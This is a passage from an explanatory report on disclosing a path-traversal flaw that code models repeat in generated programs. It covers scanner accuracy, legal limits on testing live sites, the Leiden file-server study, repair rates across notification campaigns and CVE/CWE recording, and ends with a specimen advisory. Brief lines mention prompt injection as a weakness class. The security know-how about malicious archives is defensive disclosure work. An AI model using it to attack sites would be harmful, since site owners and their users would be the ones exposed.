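The researcher can first test the rule on her fifty generated programs, since she already knows which twenty have the flaw. Suppose it flags 14 of the 20 flawed programs and 3 of the 30 safe ones. Among 1,000 programs with the same 40% rate, it would flag 280 flawed programs and 60 safe ones, so 82% of its alerts would be right. But a public search also returns code by people and other models, which may have the flaw less often. If only 10% of 1,000 programs from the search have it, the same rule would flag 70 flawed programs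 and 90 safe ones, so most of its alerts would be wrong. She would need to confirm each alert before writing to anybody.

The platform can count the affected programs more completely than anyone else. It may have each customer's original request, the date and the model version, which would let it list every program whose customer asked for an unpacking function before the model repair. It can also test a copy of each program with the malicious archive, without touching the live site.

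A platform may not want to help repair the affected programs. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 web hosting companies and web agencies about the vulnerability notifications they receive. Most handled these notifications routinely and removed phishing pages and malware, but they regarded flaws in a website's own code as the customer's problem. Low fees and the number of sites broken into every day gave them little reason to do more, and they blamed careless owners. An app-building platform has less excuse because its product wrote the code, but Lovable's terms of service also make flaws in that code the customer's responsibility.

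### Legal limits on testing live sites

Palmer and Low found Lovable's exposed databases by scanning live projects, with requests that mostly read data. A scan for the missing path check would be more intrusive, because it would upload an archive that tries to write a file outside its folder on somebody else's server. Without the owner's permission, the researcher could fairly safely identify sites that the platform built, but not which of them have the flaw.

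The law gives a researcher only partial protection. In 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). But a researcher can't use that policy as a defence in court, and it doesn't stop a site's owner from suing (Krebs on Security, *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”*, 2022).

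A Portuguese decree that took effect on 3 April 2026 created a legal exemption for security researchers, according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*. To qualify, researchers must not seek economic advantage or violate the protection of personal data, among other conditions listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. A scan that requests every row of a customer database would probably break the data protection condition. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) adds that researchers must delete any data they obtain within 10 days of the repair. A researcher with data from 170 programs could therefore have 170 different deletion dates, and would have no deadline for a program that its owner never repairs.

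The British government's plans in May 2026 were much narrower. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the proposed defence covered only scanning, and the researcher would have had to stop as soon as she identified a flaw. She could not have confirmed that the flaw was real, although site owners usually ask for proof before they act. Only about 300 people held the required accreditation, and they would have had to run the tests themselves. The government had not said whether a test run by an AI system would count.

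American state legislatures haven't settled that question either. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills on advanced AI and finds no safe harbour for research done with a model's help. The bills regulate AI developers, so the legal risk to a researcher is indirect.

The safest way for a lone researcher to confirm that a program has the flaw is to download its published code and run it on her own machine. She avoids testing other people's servers, but she can only check programs whose code is published.

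### The Leiden path traversal study

Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), a team from Leiden University and a technical university in Iran, used this approach on a large scale in *Eradicating the Unseen*. They looked for one insecure way of writing a small file server in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser. The server adds the path from the requested address to the name of a public folder and returns the file it finds there. It never checks that the result is still inside the folder, so a visitor can read other files on the machine. This is path traversal again, but for reading files instead of writing them, and people were spreading the mistake long before code models could.

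The oldest copy the team found was in a snippet shared on GitHub in 2010. In 2012, 2014 and 2018, commenters warned that it was vulnerable, but others insisted it was safe, in one case after testing it. Testing probably misled them, because browsers and common download tools clean up an address before sending it, which removes the dangerous part, while an attacker can use software that leaves the address unchanged. The code also spread to Stack Overflow, several Node.js courses and a Mozilla community document that wasn't corrected until 2022. One Stack Overflow page with the vulnerable code has had more than 758,000 views. A working demonstration might have ended the argument in 2012, which is a good reason to include one in any private report.

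To find the copies, the team searched GitHub for the names of standard functions, since programmers often rename their variables but can't rename these functions. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query. The team's software got around this limit by collecting words from the files it had already downloaded, adding one of them to the query and searching again. It skipped words that appear in nearly every file because they don't narrow the search, and words with fewer than 100 results because they waste queries.

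Semgrep, one of the scanners from the Feature-Security Table study, then checked the files. The team ran each flagged program on its own computers, in an isolated environment called a container. They put a file with random contents outside the public folder and tried to fetch it through the server. If the server returned the random text, the program had the flaw.

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
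| Keyword search | 41,870 files in 40,546 projects |
| Scanner | 8,397 flagged files |
| Automatic start in a container | 4,489 running programs |
| Attack test | 1,756 confirmed programs |
| Automatic patch that passed the tests | 1,600 patches |

The attack worked on only 39% of the flagged programs that ran. If the team had written to owners after the scanner stage, most of its messages would have described a flaw the team could not demonstrate. The confirmed cases had a median severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

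The total is certainly too low. Almost half of the flagged programs, 3,908 in all, did not start automatically. The team tried the 30 most popular of these by hand and found that nine were vulnerable. If the same share of all 3,908 were vulnerable, there would be nearly 1,200 more, though popular projects may not be typical. The team also did not search private code or follow up forks, the copies that other people make of a project. The most popular project in the set had more than 5,200 forks.

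### Writing and testing the patches

The programs differed in their names and layout, so no single patch would work for all of them. The team asked GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to write a separate patch for each. At first, when they simply told a chatbot to fix the flaw, it changed unrelated code or introduced new flaws. Some patches included the requested path in the server's reply, which could let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser.

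Two of the researchers therefore chose the repair themselves and used the model only to fit it into the code. The patch had to reject any request whose path contained two consecutive dots, and change nothing else. This check is cruder than working out where the path leads, and it also blocks harmless files with consecutive dots in their names. But it works on different operating systems, and an owner can read it in a few seconds.

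Each patch then had to pass four tests. The program still had to start the same way and give the same response code to an ordinary request. Every attack had to fail, and a second scanner, CodeQL, had to confirm that the new check applied to the requested path. If a patch failed, the model tried again, up to 20 times by default. These tests could miss damage to other parts of a program because they requested only the front page. The team told owners that a model had written the patch.

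According to the paper, the team generated 1,600 patches and tested them on its own machines. Owners had repaired 63 projects. Leiden University's news item about the research, *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years*, instead reports that around 1,600 of the projects "have already been patched".

### Who received a report, and who repaired

The team could not write privately to 1,756 owners, so it chose how to contact each one based on the project's popularity, measured in GitHub stars, which users award much like bookmarks. For projects with more than 200 stars, it looked for a security policy or a published email address and wrote to the owner manually. For the rest, it opened an issue, a public message on the project's page, which gave no details of the flaw and asked the owner to turn on GitHub's private reporting feature or suggest another channel. If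 the flaw was still there after 30 days, the software sent a pull request with the patch.

The team narrowed the campaign as replies came in. It dropped projects with five stars or fewer, since some were not in real use, and later dropped those that hadn't changed in the past year. It chose not to collect developers' email addresses from the project histories, to protect their privacy and because the messages might end up as spam.

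| Channel | Projects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to a popular project | 31 | 13 repaired (42%) |
| Public issue without details | 245 | 70 reacted (29%) |
| Public pull request with a patch | 433 | 50 repaired (12%), 46 by accepting the patch |
| All full reports, private or by pull request | 464 | 63 repaired (14%) |
| All confirmed projects | 1,756 | 63 repaired (3.6%) |

Private reports did much better than pull requests, and chance doesn't explain the gap. The Wilson interval for private reports is wide, at 26% to 59%, because they went to only 31 projects, but it still lies entirely above the interval for pull requests, which ends at 15%. However, the private reports went to well-known projects with active maintainers, who might have accepted a pull request just as readily. Nobody assigned the channels at random, so the table doesn't show how much privacy itself helped.

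The last two rows matter for the earlier example, in which owners repaired 14% of 10,000 flawed programs. In the Leiden study, that was the repair rate among owners who received a full report, and almost three-quarters of the confirmed projects never got one. Across all confirmed projects, the rate was 3.6%. At that rate, 9,640 programs would still be flawed after 90 days, rather than 8,600, even if the model were repaired perfectly.

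Most owners did not answer, and about 360 of the pull requests stayed open. Owners closed 24, four of them because they preferred to write their own repair. Among those who gave reasons, some used the code only for development or testing, one had stopped maintaining the project, and two took the message for spam. One of the four who wrote their own repair was responsible for a web development course at a leading American university and also corrected the course material. Correcting the material may do more good than most of the other repairs, because it stops students from copying the mistake.

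### How a public message reveals the flaw

A public pull request shows everyone what the flaw is, where it is and how to repair it. This does little harm if the owner accepts it the same day, but if the owner never looks, the request remains a public notice of the flaw for as long as the page exists. The Leiden campaign left about 360 such notices.

An issue without details is safer, but it can still reveal the flaw. A single vague issue gives an attacker almost no information. But if one security researcher asks the maintainers of forty unrelated file servers to turn on private reporting, an attacker can compare the programs and look for what they have in common, which is easy when they all repeat the same flaw. Akhoundali and colleagues avoided issues on popular projects for this reason.

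Private reports often get no response. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of cloud programs with more access rights than they need, reports that its researchers emailed the owners of five applications on 2 June 2026 with findings and advice. They avoided public channels so as not to help attackers, and none of the owners had replied when the paper was written.

Public notification is easier to justify once a flaw has been published. In 2020, CERT/CC asked GitHub for help with CVE-2020-8597, a flaw in pppd, a program for dial-up and similar connections. Thousands of projects had copied its source code, including versions of Android and robot football software. GitHub Security Lab, the company's research team, is normally reluctant to send mass messages. It sent public pull requests in this case because the flaw was already public, attackers might be able to use it remotely, and many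 owners probably didn't know their projects had it. The pull requests could show attackers which projects to target, but attackers could already find out how the flaw worked.

Under the schedule for the missing path check, the researcher should therefore contact projects only by private message until the advisory comes out on day 30. After that, public pull requests make sense for projects that publish their code and have not answered.

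### Repair rates in other campaigns

Mass pull requests have had very uneven results. After the large Java repositories stopped accepting unencrypted HTTP connections, Leitschuh sent his first set to repair projects that still used HTTP to download components from other repositories. He and Way count 1,596 pull requests, of which owners merged or otherwise accepted about 40%. GitHub Security Lab puts the number sent at more than 1,700. He used a short Python script built around "one nasty regular expression", and it kept running into GitHub's limits on automated requests.

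GitHub Security Lab adapted that script for the pppd flaw and sent 1,964 pull requests. Owners merged 45 of them, or 2.3%, in the first 72 hours. The final share was presumably higher, but the JHipster campaign ended at 2.3% too.

The size of the change probably explains part of the difference. Changing an HTTP address to HTTPS adds one letter, and any developer can see what it does. The pppd patch changed a message-length check in old C code that many of the project owners had copied without reading. The fix for the missing path check is somewhere in between. It is short, but the shopkeeper has never read any of his code and wouldn't understand even a one-letter change.

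GitHub also made such campaigns harder to repeat. To find affected projects, Leitschuh used a service that ran CodeQL rules on many projects' code at once. Akhoundali and colleagues report that GitHub withdrew the service in 2022.

In 2026, AI produced confirmed findings far faster than before, but repairs did not keep pace. Anthropic's count on 22 May, quoted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), was 1,596 reported vulnerabilities and 97 patches. By 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 5,087 reported vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and patched 629, or 12% of those reported. Even if all 629 patches were for vulnerabilities reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have been unpatched more than five months later.

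Lbath and colleagues compiled figures for several programmes, including Patch the Planet, in which the security company Trail of Bits works with OpenAI. The table lists some of these figures alongside those from the earlier campaigns.

| Campaign | Reports | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws, to October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
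| HTTP downloads, public pull requests | 1,596 | about 640 | about 40% |
| Anthropic, reports that an outside firm had reviewed | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Leiden, all full reports | 464 | 63 | 14% |
| Anthropic, reports sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| pppd, public pull requests, first 72 hours | 1,964 | 45 | 2.3% |

The smallest programmes have the highest repair rates. Project Zero and Big Sleep choose a few important targets, and the owners are often large companies with security staff. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes also differ in the severity, accuracy and age of their reports, so the method of contact can't explain all of the difference in rates. The same caution applies to Anthropic's two rows. Outside review may have made owners five times as likely to repair a flaw, but the reviewed reports may also have been older or more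 serious.

Patches help, though the evidence for this comes mostly from the companies that supply them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company brought patches to program owners, who merged 37 in the campaign's first weeks. A later count on the company's *From the maintainers* page lists 679 written patches, of which owners had merged 472 (70%) and 207 were still open. Those two numbers add up to exactly 679, so the page may not count rejected patches. The larger gap is between finding issues and writing patches, because two-thirds of the 2,055 issues had no patch.

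The maintainers Trail of Bits quotes were very pleased. One said the findings were all correct and the patches needed only small changes, and complained that other AI-generated reports are usually wrong about what the project is meant to protect against. Trail of Bits chose the quotations, but the complaint is believable, because a model that reads only the code has little evidence of what the project's owner considers a danger.

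Owners can also get too many reports. Anthropic said in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug. Companies that scanned their own code with Anthropic's tools patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributed this to the companies repairing code they controlled, without having to go through volunteers or a disclosure process. It didn't report how many vulnerabilities the companies found, so their patch rate can't be compared with the maintainers'.

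Lbath and colleagues similarly conclude from their records that AI helps most when the people who find the flaws can also repair them. For generated programs, this suggests that the platform is best placed to make the repairs. If it can edit the programs it hosts, or offer each customer a finished repair inside the product, it will very likely do better at getting them repaired than any outsider who can only email the owners.

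### Contacting the owners of generated programs

Suppose the platform has repaired the programs it can, and the coordinator has a list of 170 others. The coordinator and the researcher can't give them all equal attention, so they have to rank them. GitHub stars would be useless, because a booking site has none. Lines of code are a poor guide too. Deng and colleagues found fewer flaws in small applications than in large ones, but more flaws per thousand lines.

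Exposure is a better measure of which programs to deal with first. A site where any visitor can upload an archive comes before one where only staff can, and a site that stores medical or payment details comes before one that stores only restaurant reviews. The Leiden team tested one part of exposure automatically by checking whether its attack worked over a network or only from the same machine.

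The time each report takes also matters. Suppose a careful private report takes an hour and leads to a repair 42% of the time, while an automatic pull request takes a person five minutes to check and succeeds 12% of the time. An hour's work then produces 0.42 repairs through private reports or about 1.4 through pull requests, so a private report is worth the time only for a program with more than three times the average exposure. The times are invented, and the 42% comes from popular projects, but the calculation suggests writing reports by hand for the programs at the top of the list and sending a standard letter to the rest.

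The form of the patch depends on whether the owner can program. If he can, the researcher can send him the changed lines and the results of four tests like the Leiden team's, which check that the site still starts, a harmless archive still unpacks, the malicious one can't write outside its folder, and nothing else has changed. A shopkeeper who doesn't program should get a letter from the platform, because he knows its name. The letter should contain a button that applies the repair or a sentence he can paste into the platform's chat, and the platform should test the result. If he can't use the button or the chat, he can switch off the upload page.

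The letters have to arrive between day 21 and day 30, and the coordinator should start with a trial batch of about ten. The Leiden team improved its approach after the first replies, and the coordinator can do the same. After that, the pace depends on how many replies the coordinator's staff can handle. If 29% of owners react, as they did to the Leiden issues, and the staff can handle ten conversations a day, the coordinator can send about 35 letters a day. The remaining 160 letters then take five days, which fits the schedule. An owner with several affected programs should get one letter that lists them all.

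A reply from an owner doesn't mean the program has been repaired. By November, owners had acknowledged 71% of Anthropic's reports but patched only 12%. Even after a patch is merged, the owner of a live site still has to publish the new version. Two weeks is a reasonable time to wait before sending a first reminder, given how long maintainers took to deal with serious bugs. If a platform hosts the program, the platform can test a copy with the malicious archive. Otherwise, the researcher has to ask the owner to run the test or give her permission to run it, since an earlier letter doesn't entitle her to attack the site.

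At some point the coordinator has to stop contacting owners. An owner who has retired the program, or who shows that nobody outside can reach the upload page, needs no more messages. For owners who never answer, one reminder and a final notice when the advisory comes out are probably enough, though the highest-ranked cases deserve a telephone call or a letter to the host. After that, an hour spent persuading the host to make folders read-only is likely to protect more people than another hour spent on silent owners. The coordinator should keep the list of unrepaired programs private and record how many there are, by channel and by the last thing that happened, so that the next person who finds an instance doesn't have to start over.

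## Recording the flaw and publishing the advisory

By day 30 the coordinator will have written to the owners it could find, and most of them won't have answered. Many other owners won't be on any list, and can learn of the flaw only if they, or someone who looks after their program, find the advisory or a catalogue entry that links to it. But security catalogues list flaws by product, and it isn't obvious which product a recurring flaw belongs to.

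### What CVE and CWE entries describe

Each CVE identifier refers to one vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit to do harm. The public record for each identifier must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, and link to a public page about the flaw.

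A CWE class describes only the type of flaw, so it doesn't identify the affected programs. CWE-22, path traversal, covers the flaws in the zip library, the booking site and the file servers in the Leiden study.

CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists a class of flaw, CWE-1427, together with one instance of it, CVE-2024-3303. CWE-1427 describes programs that build a language model's prompt in such a way that the model can't distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. CVE-2024-3303 records a case in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, where an attacker could extract the contents of private issues. A GitLab administrator can compare the installed version with the version numbers in the CVE record. Administrators of other products can learn from the CWE entry what to look for, but they can't tell from it whether their product has the flaw.

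The researcher should choose the class herself, even if a language model drafts the rest of the advisory. In research that Obinna Okeke presented at a July 2026 forum of the CVE Program (2026), models often got the family of weaknesses right but picked the wrong class within it.

### How the rules count similar flaws

A CVE numbering authority is an organisation that may assign CVE identifiers within an agreed scope, often a supplier covering its own products. Under the current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, the main test for giving two flaws separate identifiers is whether they are independently fixable. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which publishes a checklist for numbering authorities, explains that it must be possible to fix the flaw by changing the affected product itself. The test dates back at least to a draft by the CVE Program (2016), which proposed it to replace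 counting by vulnerability type.

When several products have similar flaws, the number of identifiers depends on why.

| Situation | Identifiers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The products share the vulnerable code | One for all of them | Programs that include the flawed zip library |
| The products do not share the code, or the authority is unsure | One for each product | Archive tools whose developers made the same mistake separately |
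| The products misuse another product that offers a secure way to do the job | One for each known vulnerable program | Python programs that call an extraction function without its path filter |
| The other product offers no secure way | One | A library whose extraction function can't check paths at all |
| The product has never been publicly available | Normally none | A company's internal stock-keeping tool |

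Two generated unpacking functions are independently fixable, because fixing the shopkeeper's site does not fix a teacher's homework portal. It is harder to decide whether they share code. JHipster's copies came from one template, so a single identifier was enough. A code model usually varies its output, but *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects. The paper examined commits from the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records.

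The rules don't specify how similar two functions have to be, or whether they need a common origin. If the authority is unsure, it should assign separate identifiers. On a strict reading, the 170 flawed sites on the coordinator's list could need 170 identifiers.

### Three ways to record the missing path check

A single identifier for the model fits the definition badly, though it would be the easiest to find. An attacker who uploads a malicious archive to the booking site damages the site, not the model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a similar argument about other problems with models, such as adversarial prompts. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, because its weights are a distinct object that people can track. NVIDIA releases its own models and so has some interest in this conclusion,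 but the definition supports the conclusion here.

A platform is a better candidate. Numbering authorities should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially if they are surprising or poorly documented, but may exclude defaults that are well documented and widely known. If the platform's starter project leaves out the path check, or its hosting lets the unpacking code write anywhere, the flaw comes close to being an insecure default. The case is stronger if the supplier changes a default setting to address a vulnerability, because other authorities should then accept that the vulnerability exists.

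Such a record can mislead owners once the platform has fixed the flaw. Records should list fixed versions, and a hosted platform would give a date instead, such as 20 October. An owner whose site was built in September could easily read "fixed on 20 October" and wrongly conclude that the site had been fixed too.

Separate identifiers work well for generated programs that other people install. For example, CVE-2026-22171 records a path traversal flaw in the media download code of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent whose developers rely heavily on code models. The record covers versions before 2026.2.19, so users can tell whether they need to upgrade. A record would be less useful for the booking site, which has one installation and no version number, and the shopkeeper doesn't search vulnerability catalogues. Each record must also name its product and link to a public page, whether or not a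 fix exists, so publishing records for 170 unrepaired sites would show attackers which sites are vulnerable.

The number of entries is also a problem. The catalogue gained 48,171 entries in 2025, and the analyst Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). If ten thousand programs lacked the path check and each got its own entry, that one mistake would add 14% to the forecast. Participants at the July forum already reported backlogs in assigning and publishing identifiers.

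Recording the flaw only under a CWE class takes almost no effort and exposes nobody. But CWE-22 is much older than code models, and nobody could learn from it that a particular model left out the check for eight months. The researcher could propose the generated function as an example for CWE-22. According to Cisco, a working group on AI now reviews AI-related submissions to the CWE catalogue.

| Record | What a defender can look up | What stays hidden |
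|---|---|---|
| One CVE identifier for the model or platform | Whether a tool they used had the problem, and during which dates | Which programs have the flaw, whether anyone has repaired them, and other models that write it |
| One CVE identifier for each program | Whether a named program is affected and which version repairs it | The common cause, and every program that nobody has examined |
| A CWE class only | What the weakness is and how to avoid it | The model, the dates and all affected products |

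A combination of CVE identifiers and an advisory works best. The platform gets one CVE identifier if the tests tie the flaw to a template or default that the platform controls. Each generated program that other people install gets its own, preferably when a repair is ready. The advisory gives the flaw's CWE class and has its own number from the coordinator, so people can refer to the flaw even if no authority assigns a CVE identifier. Any CVE records can link to the advisory, which explains how they are related.

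The researcher has to first ask the numbering authority with the most appropriate scope, which for a model may be its developer. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns no identifiers for flaws on its own servers or for misconfigurations, and its policy excludes model behaviour and content, so a request about a flaw that its model repeats in code would very likely fail. Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026 for software and services that it develops, maintains or distributes. That scope probably doesn't cover a customer's booking site.

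Before publication, a researcher who disagrees with an authority's decision that there is no vulnerability has to use the CVE Program's dispute process. After publication, if the authority refuses or doesn't reply for 72 hours, the decision passes to a supervising organisation, called a Root, which can direct another authority to assign the identifier. The August rules also require every authority to accept requests without imposing terms that would interfere with assignment or publication. An authority that fails to do so loses its right to decide first. This could help a researcher who doesn't want to accept a company's secrecy conditions in order to get an identifier.

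### The marks on the Lovable record

MITRE, the non-profit organisation that acts as the CVE Program's secretariat, assigned one identifier for the whole platform in the Lovable case and rated the severity 9.3 out of 10. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability catalogue, publishes a copy of the record that lists a single affected product, "Lovable", up to 15 April 2025. NIST has not added its own assessment.

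A customer who searches for Lovable will find the problem, its severity and links to Palmer's account, but can't use the date to tell whether a site is safe, because Linkable's access rules were still wrong in late May. The record also omits how many projects Palmer and Low found and how an owner can check a table.

The CWE class is also only partly right. MITRE chose CWE-863, incorrect authorisation, which suits a table with a badly written rule. CWE-862, missing authorisation, is a better fit for a table with no rule, so someone searching for CWE-862 would miss the record.

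The record has two marks, both still there in October 2026. The first is "exclusively hosted service", which an authority must use when every product in a record exists only as a fully hosted service. This is true of Lovable's platform, but the exposed data was in customers' own databases, and their owners had to correct the rules. When a webmail service has a flaw, the provider repairs it once and users usually do nothing. In January 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which governs the CVE Program, planned a conference panel on cloud vulnerabilities and "no-action CVEs", the programme's name for such cases. An owner who mistook the Lovable record for a no-action CVE would leave the database open.

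The second mark, "disputed", requires an explanation, which here is Lovable's argument that customers are responsible for their own data. In that argument, Lovable objects to who should make the repair but doesn't deny that strangers could read the tables. Someone who filters out disputed records to save time would therefore miss this flaw.

The CVE Board (2025) discussed permanently disputed records in October. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final decision, while others preferred to show both sides and let users judge. A final decision would be quicker to read, but showing both sides suits a recurring flaw better because the platform and the owner each have something to repair. The explanation needs to be precise. For the missing path check, it could read: "The supplier agrees that generated sites can have this flaw but considers owners responsible for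 repairing them."

### What the CVE Program has said about AI

An authority cannot refuse an identifier just because a product uses AI, since the rules forbid basing the decision on the type of technology alone. The rules don't settle whether a model's tendency to write insecure code counts as a vulnerability in the model. If an authority can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should lean towards assigning an identifier. A researcher can cite this when requesting one, but may still be refused.

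By October 2025 the programme's AI working group had drafted a playbook for companies that release products with AI in them. It covered problems such as prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models. A booking site that a model wrote with a missing check fits that description, though the finished site may contain no AI.

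The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* covers AI companies that find flaws. Participants must have people validate each finding. They must also identify the product by a repository or download, and many generated sites have neither.

Research on the catalogue has the same gap in its categories. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI. The booking site's flaw would fit best under "non-AI", although a model wrote it. A newer format, GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026), lets a publisher mark that AI helped to prepare a vulnerability record. That mark doesn't identify who or what wrote the flawed code, and the CVE rules don't require a record to include this information.

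### Tracing published flaws to coding tools

Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to recover this missing information from the histories of open-source projects. Their tracker, the Vibe Security Radar, starts from published advisories and looks for the commit (a recorded change to a project's code) that repaired each flaw. It then uses the project's history to find the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines, and checks that commit for a signature, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address, from any of 40 coding tools. Finally, it uses a language model to check whether the signed commit caused the flaw.

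The order of these steps matters because coding agents also write repairs. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searches for similar signatures on the commits behind reviewed GitHub advisories, but a signature on a repair doesn't show who wrote the flaw.

By March 2026 the Radar had confirmed 74 cases, 14 of them critical and 25 high in severity, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*. Only 18 dated from 2025, while 35 came from March 2026. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* page, with coverage to 24 March, lists 78 cases from 46,831 advisories. Only 24% of those advisories came with a fix, so the Radar could trace at most about 11,200 of them.

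Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, estimates the real number at five to ten times what the Radar detects, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. He bases this on projects such as OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories. Its developers had removed most traces of AI tools, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. The real number is surely higher than the Radar's count, but the size of his correction is a judgement based on a few projects that use AI unusually heavily.

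The comparison between tools is weaker still. Claude Code appears most often, mainly because it "always leaves a signature", according to Zhao in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Copilot's suggestions inside an editor leave none. If two tools each introduced 100 flaws, and one signed 95% of its commits and the other 5%, the Radar would find about 95 flaws from the first and 5 from the second. Claude Code is also very widely used, so it would probably have many cases even if every tool signed its work.

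Dividing 74 by the number of advisories also doesn't give the AI share of vulnerabilities. Zhao told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that his team had detected no AI in the other cases, but that they were not necessarily human-written. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, had a similar difficulty. It counted 850,157 Claude Code commits only by combining several detection methods, and even that total may be too low. It therefore calls for a standard line in each commit that names the AI tool.

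A standard signature that named the exact model version in each commit would also help a coordinator, because owners could search their own histories for the versions in an advisory. The Radar can't find the shopkeeper's site, which has no public code, no advisory and no repair. As Zhao points out, an attacker who finds one pattern in one AI-written program can "scan for it across thousands of repositories".

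### What to put in the advisory

An ordinary advisory can be short because the reader only has to compare a version number and upgrade. For a flaw repeated by a code model, the reader has to work out whether a program has the flaw and then repair it, possibly without knowing how to program. The advisory should therefore open with a question the program's owner can answer, such as "Can visitors upload zip files to your site?"

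The advisory should name each affected model and platform, with the dates when customers could use them and the exact versions, if the researcher has those. Most owners will find the dates more useful than the versions, because they may remember building a site in June but never knew which model the platform used that month. The advisory should also warn that sites built before the end date are still flawed. If an owner later asked an agent to add a feature, the date of that change matters too.

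Readers can use the recurrence rate to judge how seriously to take a possible match. At 40%, an owner whose site fits the description has good reason to test it the same day, while at 1% a busy agency might start with its most exposed sites. The advisory should state, next to the interval, that the rate comes from an experiment. Otherwise, journalists may report that 40% of the platform's sites are open to attack.

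An advisory that includes a detection rule should also give the rule's error rates. In the researcher's test, 6 of the 33 programs that her rule did not flag (18%) had the flaw. An owner whose scan finds nothing still has a fair chance of being vulnerable, so the advisory should also recommend testing the program by running it.

The repair section should describe the required behaviour, include a tested code example and give non-programmers a sentence to paste into the platform's chat. The advisory should describe temporary protections near the top, because most owners of generated programs can't update immediately. The CVE Program's pilot recommends that AI companies describe protections for people in this situation.

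### How much an owner needs to test

Owners can't test their sites without some information that would also help an attacker. A test for the missing path check could use an archive containing one empty file, named so that a flawed site would extract it one folder above the destination. If the file appears there, the site is flawed. An attacker would only have to change the file's name and contents to turn the test into an attack.

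Withholding that test would achieve little, because programmers have known about malicious archives for years and the advisory has to describe the flaw clearly enough for people to repair it. Without a test, an owner might wrongly trust the scanner or a model's assurance that the code is safe. The harmless archive should come out with the advisory, along with advice to use it on a copy of the site.

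Owners don't need the archive that overwrites working files, so the researcher can hold it back until day 60 as planned. She should also hold back any script that searches the internet for sites built by the platform, because only someone looking for other people's sites needs it.

The same distinction would have worked for Lovable. A short set of instructions would have been enough for an owner to log out and request the site's own tables. A tool that requests tables from every project in a public showcase is much more useful to an attacker. But when an attack is difficult to build, as with the memory flaw in PHP, a working example gives attackers far more than a description does, and the platform should run the test for its customers instead.

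### A specimen advisory

Everything in this example is invented. The prefix CVE-1900 is the one the CVE Program sets aside for examples.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Missing path check in archive-unpacking code written by ExampleModel 3 |
| Published | 12 November 2026, version 1 |
| Identifiers | Advisory EX-2026-014; CVE-1900-10001 for ExampleBuilder's starter project; weakness type CWE-22 |
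| Are you affected? | Possibly, if people can upload zip files to your program and ExampleModel 3 wrote or changed that feature between 3 March and 20 October 2026. Many customers used this model through ExampleBuilder. Later improvements to either product do not repair your program. |
| What can happen | Someone who uploads a specially made archive can overwrite files outside the upload folder and may be able to take over the site. |
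| What to do today | Switch off archive uploads until you have tested the site. If you can't, ask your host to stop the upload feature from writing to other folders. |
| How to test | On a copy of the site, upload the test archive attached to this advisory. It contains one empty file, marker.txt. If the file appears outside the upload folder, the site has the flaw. ExampleBuilder customers can press "Test my uploads" instead. |
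| Code scanner rule | Attached. It found 14 of 20 flawed programs and wrongly flagged 3 of 30 safe ones. No alert does not mean that your program is safe. |
| How to repair it | Before writing each file, work out its full destination, following any links, and reject it if it falls outside the upload folder. Example code is attached. Then test again with both an ordinary archive and the test archive. |
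| How common it is | In our test, 20 of 50 working programs had the flaw (40%; 95% interval 28% to 54%). This is not the share of existing sites with the flaw. |
| Progress | Since 20 October, 2 of 50 new test programs from ExampleBuilder have had the flaw. The company found 412 flawed sites, repaired 242 and wrote to the owners of the other 170. Nobody knows how many sites on other hosts have it. |
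| Held back until 12 December | The archive that overwrites working files, and the full set of test requests |

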